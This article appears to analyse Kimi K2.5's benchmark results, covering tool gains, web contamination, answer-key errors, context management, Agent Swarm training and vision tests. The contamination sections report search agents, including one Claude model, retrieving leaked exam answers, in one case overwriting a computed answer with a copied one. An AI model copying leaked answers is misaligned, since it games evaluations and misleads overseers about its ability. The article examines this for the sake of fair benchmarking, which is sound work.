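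Comparing gains from tools is fairer when the models run in the same setup. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a paper on whether search agents really search, tested several models, including K2.5's successor, Kimi K2.6, with the same search software, context limit and number of attempts. Tools added 9.0 points to K2.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam, and the paper lists K2.6 among the models that gained little. MiniMax M2.5 gained 5.8 points and Seed 2.0 gained 8.0.

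That is less than half of the 20.1 points that Moonshot reported for K2.5, but the two figures were scored differently. *LiveBrowseComp* gave each model four attempts at a question and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. A model with a 20% chance of answering correctly on each independent attempt has a 59% chance of being right at least once in four. Repeated attempts therefore raise the score without tools and leave less room for tools to improve it. Seed 2.0 reached 50.2% without tools, the same score that K2.5 got with tools in one attempt. The result gives reason to doubt that Kimi models gain unusually much from tools in every setup, but it doesn't show that Moonshot's figure for K2.5 is wrong.

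Scores without tools depend less on the setup and are easier to check. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested all three closed rivals on the exam's text questions, using its official prompt. Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4%, GPT-5.2 33.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 30.0%. All three scores are within 3 points of the full-exam scores in Moonshot's table, and in the same order.

### Could K2.5 have found the answers online?

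A model that can search the web may come across the exam online, even if its training data contained none of the questions. NIST, the US standards agency, describes internet access during a test as a common cause of contamination.

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam put the questions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and require users to request access. But several people with access have uploaded open copies. Han and colleagues at Scale AI looked for such copies in the search logs of three agents from the search company Perplexity. They counted a question as contaminated if an agent had retrieved a Hugging Face address that contained the letters "hle".

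Each agent had retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of the questions. In one log, the agent calculated an answer, then replaced it with a different one from the copy. The agents also scored higher on the contaminated questions, by more than 10 points for one agent and 20 for another.

Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. That drop on 3.4% of the questions changes the overall score by only about 0.5 points, or 13 questions. Even if the copies had turned every one of those answers from wrong to right, they would have added 3.4 points, less than K2.5's lead over Gemini.

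Moonshot blocked K2.5's access to Hugging Face, according to the launch post, *Kimi K2.5*. That should have removed the best-known source of leaked answers, and it may have put K2.5 at a disadvantage if its rivals had no such block. Any disadvantage was probably small, because Han and colleagues found that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page when using those companies' own search tools.

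Blocking one site doesn't stop a model from finding the questions elsewhere, such as on GitHub, in forum threads, or in research papers that print examples from the exam. To estimate how much such pages matter, Han and colleagues limited the Perplexity agents to pages from before the exam's release. Scores fell, especially for the agent that searched most thoroughly. Some of the newer pages may have contained leaked answers, but others may just have had useful information, and the date filter was imperfect. The test shows that newer pages helped, but not how much of the help was contamination.

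In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 149 medical questions from the exam to Tongyi Deep Research, an open-weight search agent from Alibaba. They used another model to judge whether the pages the agent opened contained the answer. For 72 of the questions, the search results included links to sites that host test questions or to the exam's own data. But the agent opened a page with both the question and its answer for only three of them, all of which it answered correctly.

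According to the paper's abstract, contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, a figure the text attributes to questions from this exam. It appears to come from comparing the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) with its score on the 77 that had no suspicious links (20.8%), but one set may be harder than the other. The three leaked answers can account for at most 2 points. With search turned off, the agent scored 15.4%, so most of its 9.4-point gain from searching must have had other causes.

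Three questions are too few for a precise estimate, and the method can miss leaks. When Wang and colleagues compared it with human checks on another medical test, it found 83% of the leaked answers. Leakage also depends heavily on the search engine. In a test on 100 questions from an older medical exam, Google's research agent opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them, compared with 9 for one competitor and none for another. Moonshot doesn't name the search engine K2.5 used.

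Leaked answers could explain K2.5's lead over Gemini only if about 110 of K2.5's correct answers depended on them, or more if Gemini benefited too. The measured rates make that unlikely for a model that couldn't open Hugging Face. Leaks could easily explain the five-question difference between K2.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, in either direction. Both groups of researchers recommend publishing records of an agent's searches, which would let others check for leaks. Moonshot describes only one safeguard, the block on Hugging Face.

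### How many of the exam's answers are wrong?

The exam also has errors. In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that research scientific literature, reported that about 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. FutureHouse noticed mistakes while testing its agents on these questions and investigated them with human review and AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. It then released a smaller set of questions that it had checked.

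The rule that leading models had to get a question wrong probably made the problem worse. If the contributor's answer was wrong, a model that answered correctly was marked wrong, so a faulty question could look like a hard one. The expert reviewers might have caught these mistakes, but they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify the answer fully.

Phan and colleagues partly replicated FutureHouse's findings. In their check, experts disagreed with the official answer on 18% of a health-focused set of questions. The rate rose to 25% when they counted disagreements more as FutureHouse had. They have since launched HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they update as people report errors.

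Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba audited all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first checked each problem, its answer and the accompanying explanation. Several AI models then attempted the question eight times, to flag cases where their answers consistently differed from the official one. Staff experts made the final decision and accepted only 668 questions without changes. When a question seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and the staff experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are still uncertain, often because checking them would require rarer expertise or an assumption that the question doesn't state.

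The 73% figure overstates the share of questions with errors that affect scores, because many of the revised questions had faults only in the explanation. Correcting the questions with a faulty problem or answer raised Gemini's accuracy on them by 29.9 points and its accuracy on all the text questions by 7.8 points. If its results on the other questions stayed about the same, the faulty ones make up about 26% of the text questions. GPT-5.2's and Claude's scores imply the same share.

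One of the wrong official answers was to a question about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each token. The question was how often the second model should accept the draft if the two models are identical. The official answer was less than 100%, because of tiny rounding differences between computer operations. In theory, the answer is exactly 100%, and a model that gave it would have lost the point.

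The table below shows how the corrections changed the scores on the text questions. Zhai and colleagues averaged five runs for each model but did not test K2.5.

| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | +7.8 |
| GPT-5.2 (high effort) | 33.4 | 43.3 | +10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | +8.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | +11.5 |

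These four models stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them changed. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9, and Claude's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank from 5.1 to 2.4.

Errors in the exam's answer key may distort scores with tools in a different way. On those questions, a model that finds the correct answer in a journal loses the point, while one that copies the wrong answer from a leaked exam gets it. This could have hurt K2.5, since Moonshot told it to search for trustworthy sources and blocked the main site with leaked copies. But nobody has published scores with tools on the corrected exam for K2.5 and these rivals. If corrections moved the gaps by the 2 to 3 points seen without tools, K2.5 would still be ahead of Gemini, but either K2.5 or GPT-5.2 Pro could come first.

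## Why does the BrowseComp score range from 60.6% to 78.4%?

Moonshot published three BrowseComp scores for Kimi K2.5: 60.6% when it worked alone, 74.9% with discard-all and 78.4% with Agent Swarm. The model was the same each time, but how much it could search differed. Out of 1,266 questions, K2.5 got about 181 more right with discard-all than without it, and about another 44 with Agent Swarm.

### How does a search run out of room?

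During a search, K2.5's context window holds the question and everything that follows, including the model's reasoning, its queries, the search results and the pages it opens. All of this stays in the window unless a rule removes it.

In a discussion on *Kimi K2.5*'s Hugging Face page, a member of the Moonshot team explained that a search returns web addresses along with the start of each page's text, cut off at, for example, 2,000 tokens. K2.5 can then open a page in full if it looks useful. If each step adds 3,000 tokens on average, K2.5 fills its 256,000-token context window after about 85 steps. A question that requires going through hundreds of websites can easily take more steps than that.

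When K2.5 runs without context management, Moonshot counts any search that overruns the context window as a failure, even if K2.5 was close to the answer. The 39.4% of questions that K2.5 failed in this setting can therefore include both questions it answered wrongly and questions it never got to answer. Moonshot hasn't published how many of each there were.

*QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a paper on a medical search agent, reports that reasoning also gets sharply worse as the text approaches the context window's limit, before it overflows. The paper describes overruns as a common symptom of a poor search plan that the agent chose early and kept following.

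### How does discard-all rescue a search?

Discard-all comes from DeepSeek, which described it in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek-V3.2 has a 128,000-token window, half the size of K2.5's, and overran it on at least roughly 20% of the BrowseComp questions. The researchers reset the search whenever the text filled 80% of the window, and the model's score rose from 51.4% to 67.6%.

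Moonshot adopted the same rule. Its team wrote in another discussion on the *Kimi K2.5* Hugging Face page that the trigger is again 80% of the window, or about 205,000 tokens. After each reset, K2.5 has no record of what it has tried. The same discussion gives 96,000 tokens as the trigger for Hide-Tool-Result on Humanity's Last Exam, a figure missing from the technical report.

The search ends when K2.5 answers or has made 500 tool calls across all resets. At 3,000 tokens per step, K2.5 would reset about every 68 steps, up to seven times before it reached the limit.

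One participant asked how K2.5 avoids repeating searches that have just failed. The rule doesn't prevent this, and Moonshot set the 500-call limit to stop endless retries. But K2.5 chooses its words partly at random, so a new attempt may take a different route. If K2.5 had a 40% chance of finding an answer before it ran out of room, and the attempts were independent, its chance would be 64% with two attempts and 78% with three. Real attempts help less, because a question K2.5 has already failed is more likely to be one it can't solve at all.

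Discard-all is stricter than giving a model several tries and counting the best one. K2.5 gets no feedback on whether its answer is right, and the search ends when it answers. A wrong answer after 20 steps stays wrong, so discard-all can only help with long searches.

Discard-all seems to help a lot on searches that overrun the context limit. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 16.2 points with it. If exactly 20% of its searches overran, discard-all must have turned about four in five of them into correct answers, and if 30% did, slightly more than half. K2.5 gained 14.3 points, equal to about 36% of the questions it had failed without discard-all.

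### Why delete everything?

DeepSeek also tested gentler methods than discard-all, which deletes a long search completely. In one, the model summarised its search so far and continued from the summary. This raised its score to only 60.2%, despite taking 364 steps on average. Another method ran several independent searches and chose the one with the fewest steps. It did about as well as discard-all but took many more steps.

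*AgentSwing* (2026), a paper on context management, shows how each method can go wrong. In one case, DeepSeek-V3.2 was trying to identify a rapper, and by its 23rd turn it had collected several wrong guesses and one good new clue. The summary kept the leading wrong guess, so the model continued to pursue it. Discard-all removed the clue along with the wrong guesses, and the model went back to searching broadly. A third method, which kept only the most recent steps, preserved the clue and led to the answer. The AgentSwing system tries several methods in parallel and continues with the most promising one. In another of the paper's cases, it chose discard-all.

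Other models have made similar gains on BrowseComp. Discard-all added 10.6 points to QuarkMedSearch's score, bringing it to 57.6%. In *LoHoSearch* (2026), which introduces a harder search test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 14.0 points on BrowseComp from discard-all combined with a step that checks the answer against the question. On the new test, the same combination added only 6.8 points, which raised the score by about two-thirds, to 16.8%.

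K2.5's 14.3-point gain is therefore normal for BrowseComp and isn't evidence that K2.5 is unusually good at recovering from failed searches. The gain may be larger or smaller for other kinds of research.

### Could other people reproduce the scores?

A user on Hugging Face reported that K2.5 scored only about 45% without context management, compared with Moonshot's 60.6%. The user had built a simple search setup with a commercial search service, a page reader and Python. They claimed to have reproduced the published results of four other developers, including DeepSeek. K2 Thinking also scored about 45% in this setup, and about 53% when the software kept only the latest tool results.

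The user suspected that Moonshot's 60.6% already included some form of context management. The Moonshot team replied that it did not, that 45% was far below the normal range, and that the two setups probably differed in some major way. It suggested using Moonshot's system prompt from Humanity's Last Exam and shortening the search results to leave K2.5 more room to reason.

In the other discussion, a user who had set the trigger at 80% of the window reported that discard-all improved the results very little.

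These informal reports come from people who didn't publish their full results, so they are weak evidence that Moonshot's scores are wrong, but better evidence that the scores are sensitive to the setup. The gap between the user's 45% and Moonshot's 60.6% is slightly larger than the gain from discard-all, although both scores were supposed to measure K2.5 without it.

### Did the closed models have the same help?

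The table below compares the models with and without context management. The scores for K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and the GPT-5.2 score without context management, come from each model's developer. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, published the rest in a table for its open-weight model MiniMax-M2.1.

| Model | Without context management | With context management | Gain | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
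| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 74.9 | +14.3 | Discard-all |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | 70.0 | +4.2 | Probably MiniMax's |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4 | 67.6 | +16.2 | Discard-all |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 47.4 | 62.0 | +14.6 | MiniMax's |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.8 | 59.2 | +21.4 | Probably MiniMax's |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.0 | 57.8 | +20.8 | Probably MiniMax's |

GPT-5.2 led K2.5 by 5.2 points, or 2.7 standard errors, without context management, but K2.5 was ahead with it. The other four models are in the same order in both columns.

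Moonshot gave no source for the Claude and Gemini scores in its table, but they very likely come from MiniMax. All four match MiniMax's to the decimal, and MiniMax announced M2.1 in December 2025, about a month before K2.5 came out. Both companies may instead have copied the scores from the same earlier source.

Unlike discard-all, MiniMax's rule lets a model continue its search with part of its history instead of starting over. When the text fills 30% of the context window, the rule keeps the model's first response, its last five responses and the tool outputs. K2.5's leads of 17.1 points over Claude and 15.7 over Gemini therefore reflect differences in both the models and the rules.

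In DeepSeek's tests, the same model scored 7.4 points higher with the discard-all rule than with summaries. A gap of that size would explain less than half of K2.5's lead over either model. The rest of the setup could matter more, since K2.5 scored about 15 points lower in the Hugging Face user's version.

Claude Opus 4.5 could well have scored higher on BrowseComp in a setup that Anthropic had designed for it. MiniMax lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model, at 19.6% without context management, while *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists it at 24.1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 covers searches by several agents working together and a "new context tool", which DeepSeek compares to discard-all. MiniMax mentions neither in its notes. The system card's results are for BrowseComp-Plus, so they can't replace the 57.8%.

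GPT-5.2 is the more important rival because it was the closest to K2.5. Moonshot's main table lists a single GPT-5.2 score, 65.8%, across the rows with and without context management. OpenAI published that score without specifying whether it had used context management. It does offer a feature that compresses long histories so that GPT-5.2 can work beyond its normal context window.

If MiniMax's 70.0% is right, K2.5's lead over GPT-5.2 falls from 9.1 points to 4.9. That is still 2.8 standard errors, so the lead is unlikely to be luck, but it could plausibly come from a difference in setup. The source of the 70.0% is also uncertain. MiniMax says in its notes that all its BrowseComp scores come from one software framework, yet its figures for GPT-5.2 without context management and for DeepSeek-V3.2 exactly match those that OpenAI and DeepSeek had published.

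The shared cell has also caused an error in the copy of the table on Nvidia's model card, *Kimi K2.5*. The cell is missing from the second row, so the scores to its right have moved one column to the left. Claude's 57.8% appears under GPT-5.2, Gemini's 59.2% under Claude and DeepSeek's 67.6% under Gemini. A reader of that copy would wrongly conclude that context management lowered GPT-5.2's score by 8 points.

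### How does Agent Swarm work?

Discard-all acts only when the window is nearly full, while Agent Swarm is meant to keep it from filling up. The coordinator has two additional tools, one that creates a helper with a name and instructions and one that sends a helper a task. Each helper returns a single message, so the coordinator never has to read the pages the helper opened.

For a question about an obscure television series with three clues about its cast, the coordinator could have one helper look for short-lived series from the right years and others look for actors who match each clue. It would then compare their lists and send new helpers to check the series that fit best. A wrong lead would fill up only one helper's context window.

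On BrowseComp, Moonshot limited the coordinator to 15 steps and each helper to 100. Six helpers could therefore make up to 600 tool calls, more than the 500 that K2.5 could make with discard-all. The launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, puts the maximum for a whole swarm at 1,500 tool calls, but Moonshot hasn't published how many helpers or calls K2.5 typically used on BrowseComp.

#### How Moonshot trained the coordinator

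Moonshot used reinforcement learning to teach K2.5 when and how to split a task. It trained only the coordinator. The helpers were copies of earlier versions of the model, kept fixed during training. Training them all together would have made it hard to tell which agents had contributed to a result, since a swarm can reach the right answer even if some helpers do poor work.

According to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5*, the coordinator's reward had three parts:

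*r* = *λ*₁ × *r*(parallel) + *λ*₂ × *r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

The first part of the reward is for creating helpers, because a coordinator otherwise tends to do all the work alone. But a coordinator could earn that part by creating many helpers with nothing useful to do, so Moonshot added the middle part, which depends on how many of the helpers' tasks are completed. The last part is for the quality of the final result.

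The weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how much the two extra rewards count. Moonshot gradually reduced both to zero, so by the end of training, using helpers increased the coordinator's reward only if they improved the result.

The training tasks included broad searches across many sources and deep searches with several lines of reasoning. The prompts didn't include instructions to work in parallel, but the tasks were hard to finish within the step limit any other way. K2.5 was therefore trained to coordinate the kind of search that BrowseComp requires.

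#### Critical steps

Moonshot measured the length of a swarm's work in critical steps. These are the steps on the slowest path through the task, and they roughly determine how long the user waits. In each stage, the coordinator's own steps count in full, but of all the helpers working at the same time, only the one that takes the most steps counts:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (coordinator's steps + steps of the slowest helper)

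Suppose the coordinator uses one step to start three helpers, which take 20, 35 and 50 steps. That stage has 51 critical steps. The coordinator then uses one step to start two more helpers, which take 10 and 30 steps, which adds 31 critical steps. Finally, it uses one step to answer. The total is 83 critical steps, although the swarm took 148 steps in all.

Adding a fourth helper with 40 steps to the first stage would increase the total work to 188 steps without changing the number of critical steps. Splitting the 50-step task evenly between two helpers would reduce the critical steps by 15, because the 35-step helper would then be the slowest. Limiting critical steps during training therefore encouraged K2.5 to divide its work evenly, but didn't discourage it from using more computing power.

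#### What did the swarm add?

Moonshot reports that the swarm scores 17.8 points higher on BrowseComp than K2.5 working alone. K2.5 could get 14.3 of those points, about four-fifths, from discard-all, which needs no helpers or special training. The swarm beats discard-all by 3.5 points, or about 2.1 standard errors. That advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain because both scores come from single runs.

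The swarm also did better on WideSearch, a test of gathering many pieces of information from different sources. The test's score, item-level F1, combines the share of the model's items that are correct with the share of the required items it found. If 80% of a model's items are correct and it found 70% of the required items, its F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 75%.

| System | WideSearch score |
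| --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 with Agent Swarm | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32.5 |

On WideSearch, Claude beat K2.5 by 3.5 points when each worked alone, and K2.5 took the lead only with the swarm. Moonshot called the swarm's 79.0% a new state of the art, but it hadn't tested GPT-5.2 on this benchmark. It had also run K2.5 without any context management, so some of the swarm's 6.3-point gain may come from avoiding context overruns, which discard-all might also have prevented.

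WideSearch shows the swarm's advantage in speed more clearly. K2.5 alone took three to more than four times as long as the swarm to reach the same score. Its time grew about fourfold as the target score rose from 30% to 70%, while the swarm stayed fast. The WideSearch task of gathering a long list of separate items is easier to divide among helpers than a BrowseComp question, where the result of one search often determines what to look for next.

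Moonshot also reports a rise from 41.6% to 58.3% on its own test, where Claude scored 45.8%. The tasks include reading more than 100 documents and downloading many files. Moonshot designed the test to reward splitting up the work, so the result is weak evidence of how the swarm would do on other tasks.

### Was 74.9% the best score in the world?

OpenAI had published a higher score, 77.9% for GPT-5.2 Pro, in December 2025, the month before Moonshot's announcement. GPT-5.2 Pro leads K2.5 with discard-all by 3.0 points, or about 38 questions. That lead is 1.8 standard errors, too small to rule out luck, but a claim to the best published score depends on which score is higher.

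Moonshot could instead have based the claim on Agent Swarm's score of 78.4%, which is 0.5 points, or about six questions, above GPT-5.2 Pro's. That lead is only 0.3 standard errors, so the two systems were effectively tied.

K2.5 with discard-all had the highest published score among the standard versions of the models. One could defend the original claim by treating GPT-5.2 Pro, at twelve times the price per token, as a separate kind of product, which OpenAI recommends for questions where "a higher-quality answer is worth the wait". But Moonshot's announcement didn't limit the claim to standard versions, and the 74.9% depended on letting K2.5 search for much longer than it could in a single context window.

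### What should a fair comparison hold constant?

Most models score higher on BrowseComp when they search more, so a comparison should account for how much each model searched. DeepSeek recommends counting the computation actually used. There are several ways to count it, and they could put different models first.

Giving every model the same number of steps is the simplest way to compare them, but steps vary greatly in size. One step might return a few lines of text and another a long report. Counting critical steps favours swarms because it leaves out most of the helpers' work. Moonshot compared Agent Swarm with discard-all by critical steps and found that the swarm reached higher accuracy in far fewer of them. The comparison would be more informative if it also included total steps.

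Tokens are a better measure of work because they include both what a model reads and what it writes. But a token takes much less computation to process on a small model than on a large one, and different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. For people choosing a model, money and time matter more. If each search used the same number of tokens, a user could run GPT-5.2 twelve times for the price of one GPT-5.2 Pro search and choose the most common answer. A user in a hurry might prefer a swarm even if it did several times as much work.

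Testers would need to give every model the same search engine, tools, context rule and total budget to find out which is better at searching. If they wanted to know which company offers the best research service, they could let each company choose its own setup, as long as it also reported the cost and time per question.

Moonshot's table combines results from several companies' setups, and Moonshot hasn't published token counts or costs for its BrowseComp runs. K2.5 was clearly among the best search models of January 2026, since it came second only to GPT-5.2 even without context management. Whether it was better than GPT-5.2 depends on which setups and budgets one considers equal.

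### Have the answers leaked?

Some BrowseComp answers have leaked onto the web, and Claude Opus 4.6 looked some of them up when Anthropic tested it. Anthropic then blocked the leaks it had found and reran the 11 affected questions, and the model still got 8 right.

Three lost questions out of 1,266 would change a score by about 0.2 points. If leaks raised K2.5's score by a similar amount, that would be far too small to explain its lead over GPT-5.2, but it would be nearly half of Agent Swarm's lead over GPT-5.2 Pro. Moonshot's notes mention blocking Hugging Face only for Humanity's Last Exam, so K2.5 may have had fewer restrictions on BrowseComp. Leaks could also have raised the 74.9% and 78.4% scores more than the 60.6%, because a model that searches for longer opens more pages and is more likely to find a leaked answer.

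## How close was K2.5 on images and video?

On the two vision tests, K2.5 trailed the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, by 2.5 points on MMMU-Pro (78.5% to 81.0%) and by 1 point on VideoMMMU (86.6% to 87.6%). Neither test involves searching the web or managing a long history, so the setups could differ less than on BrowseComp. They could still have differed in how many video frames a model received or whether it could zoom in on an image.

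### How does K2.5 take in a lecture?

For the vision tests, Moonshot averaged three runs and let K2.5 write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. On MMMU-Pro, it followed the official procedure and put the images before the text. A language model reads its input in order, so K2.5 processed each image before the question, but it could refer back to the image while it reasoned.

For VideoMMMU, Moonshot took 128 evenly spaced frames from each lecture video. The videos average about eight and a half minutes, so K2.5 got roughly one frame every four seconds.

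The technical report, *Kimi K2.5*, describes how MoonViT-3D, the part of the model that processes images, handles these frames in groups of four consecutive frames. It divides each frame into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It compares patches across all four frames, then averages the numbers for patches in the same position. The language model receives only the averages, so four frames take up as much of the context window as one. A typical lecture becomes 32 averaged frames, each covering about 16 seconds.

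If a slide stays on screen for those 16 seconds, the four frames are nearly identical and averaging them loses very little. If the lecturer changes slides partway through, the averages mix the two slides. Some information about the change can survive, because MoonViT-3D compares the frames before averaging them.

K2.5's 86.6% is good evidence that it can read a lecture and apply what it teaches. Most of what a student needs is in writing, diagrams and worked examples, which usually stay in view long enough to appear in at least one frame. The score is weak evidence that K2.5 can follow fast action, because lectures rarely depend on it. A golf swing, for example, takes about a second and could fall entirely between two frames.

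The frames also leave out the sound. Some VideoMMMU questions are about what the speaker said, and Moonshot doesn't mention audio or a transcript in its description of the test, so K2.5 apparently had to answer those questions from the images alone. Gemini can process audio, but Google DeepMind doesn't specify in its results table whether it did so on this test. If it did, K2.5's one-point deficit may partly come from not having the sound.

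### Do the rivals' scores match their makers' own?

The table below compares the scores Moonshot reported for the rival models with those published by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It includes CharXiv, a test of reasoning about charts from scientific papers, because all three companies have published scores on it. An asterisk again marks a score that Moonshot measured itself.

| Test | Rival | Moonshot's table | The maker's own score |
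| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.2 | 79.5* | 79.5 |
| MMMU-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 70.6 (73.9 with image cropping) |
| VideoMMMU | Gemini 3 Pro | 87.6 | 87.6 |
| VideoMMMU | GPT-5.2 | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| VideoMMMU | Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.4* | – |
| CharXiv | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| CharXiv | GPT-5.2 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| CharXiv | Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.2* | 65.7 (68.7 with image cropping) |

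Moonshot measured Claude at 67.2% on CharXiv, 1.5 points above Anthropic's own result without tools. Anthropic published its figures in February 2026, after K2.5's launch, so Moonshot couldn't have copied them. On this test at least, Moonshot did not understate its rival's score. That makes Claude's 84.4% on VideoMMMU, which comes only from Moonshot's testing, somewhat more credible.

The cropping tool, which lets Claude enlarge part of an image, added about 3 points to its score on each test. Python raised GPT-5.2's score by only 0.9 points on MMMU-Pro but by 6.6 on CharXiv, to 88.7%. Moonshot trained K2.5 to edit and measure images with code, but published a separate score with tools for only one image test, ZeroBench. Python might have improved K2.5's results on charts, but it improved GPT-5.2's too.

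Even without tools, companies can get different scores for the same model. Google DeepMind lists GPT-5.1 at 80.4% on VideoMMMU, while OpenAI lists it at 82.9%. That 2.5-point difference is larger than K2.5's gap to either Gemini or GPT-5.2 on the same test, so a different setup could easily change the order of those three models.

### Where was K2.5 strongest and weakest?

K2.5 did best at reading documents and understanding long videos. It trailed on charts and on BabyVision, a test of visual reasoning that depends little on language.

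| Test | What the model does | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OCRBench | Reads text in images | 92.3 | 80.7* | 86.5* | 90.3* |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 | Turns document pages into text | 88.8 | 85.7 | 87.7* | 88.5 |
| LongVideoBench | Answers questions about long videos | 79.8 | 76.5* | 67.2* | 77.7* |
| LVBench | Answers questions about very long videos | 75.9 | – | 57.3 | 73.5* |
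| CharXiv | Reasons about scientific charts | 77.5 | 82.1 | 67.2* | 81.4 |
| BabyVision | Solves visual puzzles | 36.5 | 34.4 | 14.2 | 49.7 |

K2.5's strength with documents fits its training. When it practised reading text in images, its reward depended on normalised edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to correct the reading, divided by the length of the text. If a model reads "invoice 1045" as "invoice 1046", one of the 12 characters is wrong, so the distance is 1/12. OmniDocBench scores use the same measure, as (1 − distance) × 100, so this reading would score 91.7. K2.5 had therefore practised almost exactly the skill the test measures. That skill is still useful, since people who scan documents also want accurate text.

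For long videos, Moonshot used 2,048 frames at half the resolution it used for lectures. In an hour-long video, that is one frame about every 1.8 seconds. K2.5 averages frames in groups of four, which cuts the space they take up by three-quarters and helps fit them into its context window. Moonshot says it tested rivals under the same conditions, but doesn't specify whether each company's service accepted 2,048 frames. A lower limit would have put a rival model at a disadvantage, and may partly explain the large gaps between K2.5 and Claude in particular.

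On BabyVision, K2.5 was 13.2 points behind Gemini but ahead of GPT-5.2 and Claude. On CharXiv, which tests chart understanding, it trailed both Gemini and GPT-5.2. Its 4.6-point deficit to GPT-5.2 there was larger than its deficit on either headline test, MMMU-Pro or VideoMMMU.

The computer-use tests also depend on vision, because the model works from screenshots. On OSWorld-Verified, K2.5 scored 63.3% and Claude 66.3%, but Moonshot measured only 20.7% for Gemini and 8.6% for GPT-5.2. Those two low scores are probably weak evidence of how well the models see. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find things on a screen, Gemini scored 72.7% and GPT-5.2 86.3%, although OpenAI ran that test with Python and notes that scores are much lower without it. Moonshot let K2.5 act only through the screen on OSWorld-Verified. If it restricted GPT-5.2 in the same way, that could explain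 part of GPT-5.2's very low score.

### How much did GPT-5.2's missing answers matter?

In Moonshot's vision tests, GPT-5.2 returned nothing for about 10% of the questions, even after three retries. Moonshot counted these as wrong and acknowledges in its launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, that this probably makes GPT-5.2's scores too low.

Suppose GPT-5.2 answers 80% of questions correctly whenever it responds. On 100 questions with 10 missing responses, it gets 80% of 90 right, or 72, and loses 8 points. More generally:

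published score = accuracy on answered questions × (1 − failure rate)

At a 10% failure rate, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the questions it answered is its published score divided by 0.9. The failures lowered its score by at most 10 points, and by that much only if it would have answered every missing question correctly.

This can affect only the scores that Moonshot measured, which are 13 of GPT-5.2's 19 on images and video. Moonshot copied the 85.9% on VideoMMMU and the 82.1% on CharXiv from OpenAI, so it can't affect those. WorldVQA is unclear because GPT-5.2's 28.0% has no asterisk, but Moonshot created the test and may have measured that score too.

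GPT-5.2's 79.5% on MMMU-Pro has an asterisk, so missing responses could have lowered it. But if 10% of the responses had been missing, GPT-5.2 would have been right on 88.3% of the questions it answered, nearly 9 points above what OpenAI measured at the same reasoning effort. It is much more likely that Moonshot copied OpenAI's score and added the asterisk by mistake, or that GPT-5.2 rarely failed to respond on this test. Either way, K2.5's one-point deficit should be about right.

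The missing answers matter more for the tests that K2.5 led. Moonshot measured GPT-5.2 on six of them:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.2, published | GPT-5.2, divided by 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MathVista | 90.1 | 82.8 | 92.0 |
| SimpleVQA | 71.2 | 55.8 | 62.0 |
| OCRBench | 92.3 | 80.7 | 89.7 |
| InfoVQA | 92.6 | 84.0 | 93.3 |
| MotionBench | 70.4 | 64.8 | 72.0 |
| LongVideoBench | 79.8 | 76.5 | 85.0 |

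With this correction, GPT-5.2 would overtake K2.5 on four of the six benchmarks. On LongVideoBench, a failure rate of just over 4% would be enough to put GPT-5.2 ahead. K2.5 would still lead on OCRBench and on SimpleVQA, which tests factual knowledge about images, even if all of GPT-5.2's missing answers had been right.

But the correction is probably too large for some tests. On the older MMMU, it would raise GPT-5.2's score from 86.7% to 96.3%. Anthropic lists GPT-5.1 at 85.4% on that test, and GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-5.1 by only 1.4 points on MMMU-Pro with Python, so a gain of nearly 11 points on MMMU is hard to believe. The failures may have been rarer on MMMU, or GPT-5.2 may have failed mostly on hard questions that it would have got wrong anyway. Moonshot didn't publish a failure rate for each test, so the true scores could be anywhere between the last two columns, or slightly higher.

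Someone choosing a model might reasonably count a missing answer as a wrong one. But these failures happened while Moonshot was having trouble getting stable access to GPT-5.2, and another customer might have had fewer.

### What did outside testers find?

Artificial Analysis ran MMMU-Pro itself and reported in *Kimi K2.5* that the model scored 75%, 3.5 points below Moonshot's figure. Moonshot averaged three runs, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The prompts, settings or method of extracting answers probably differed.

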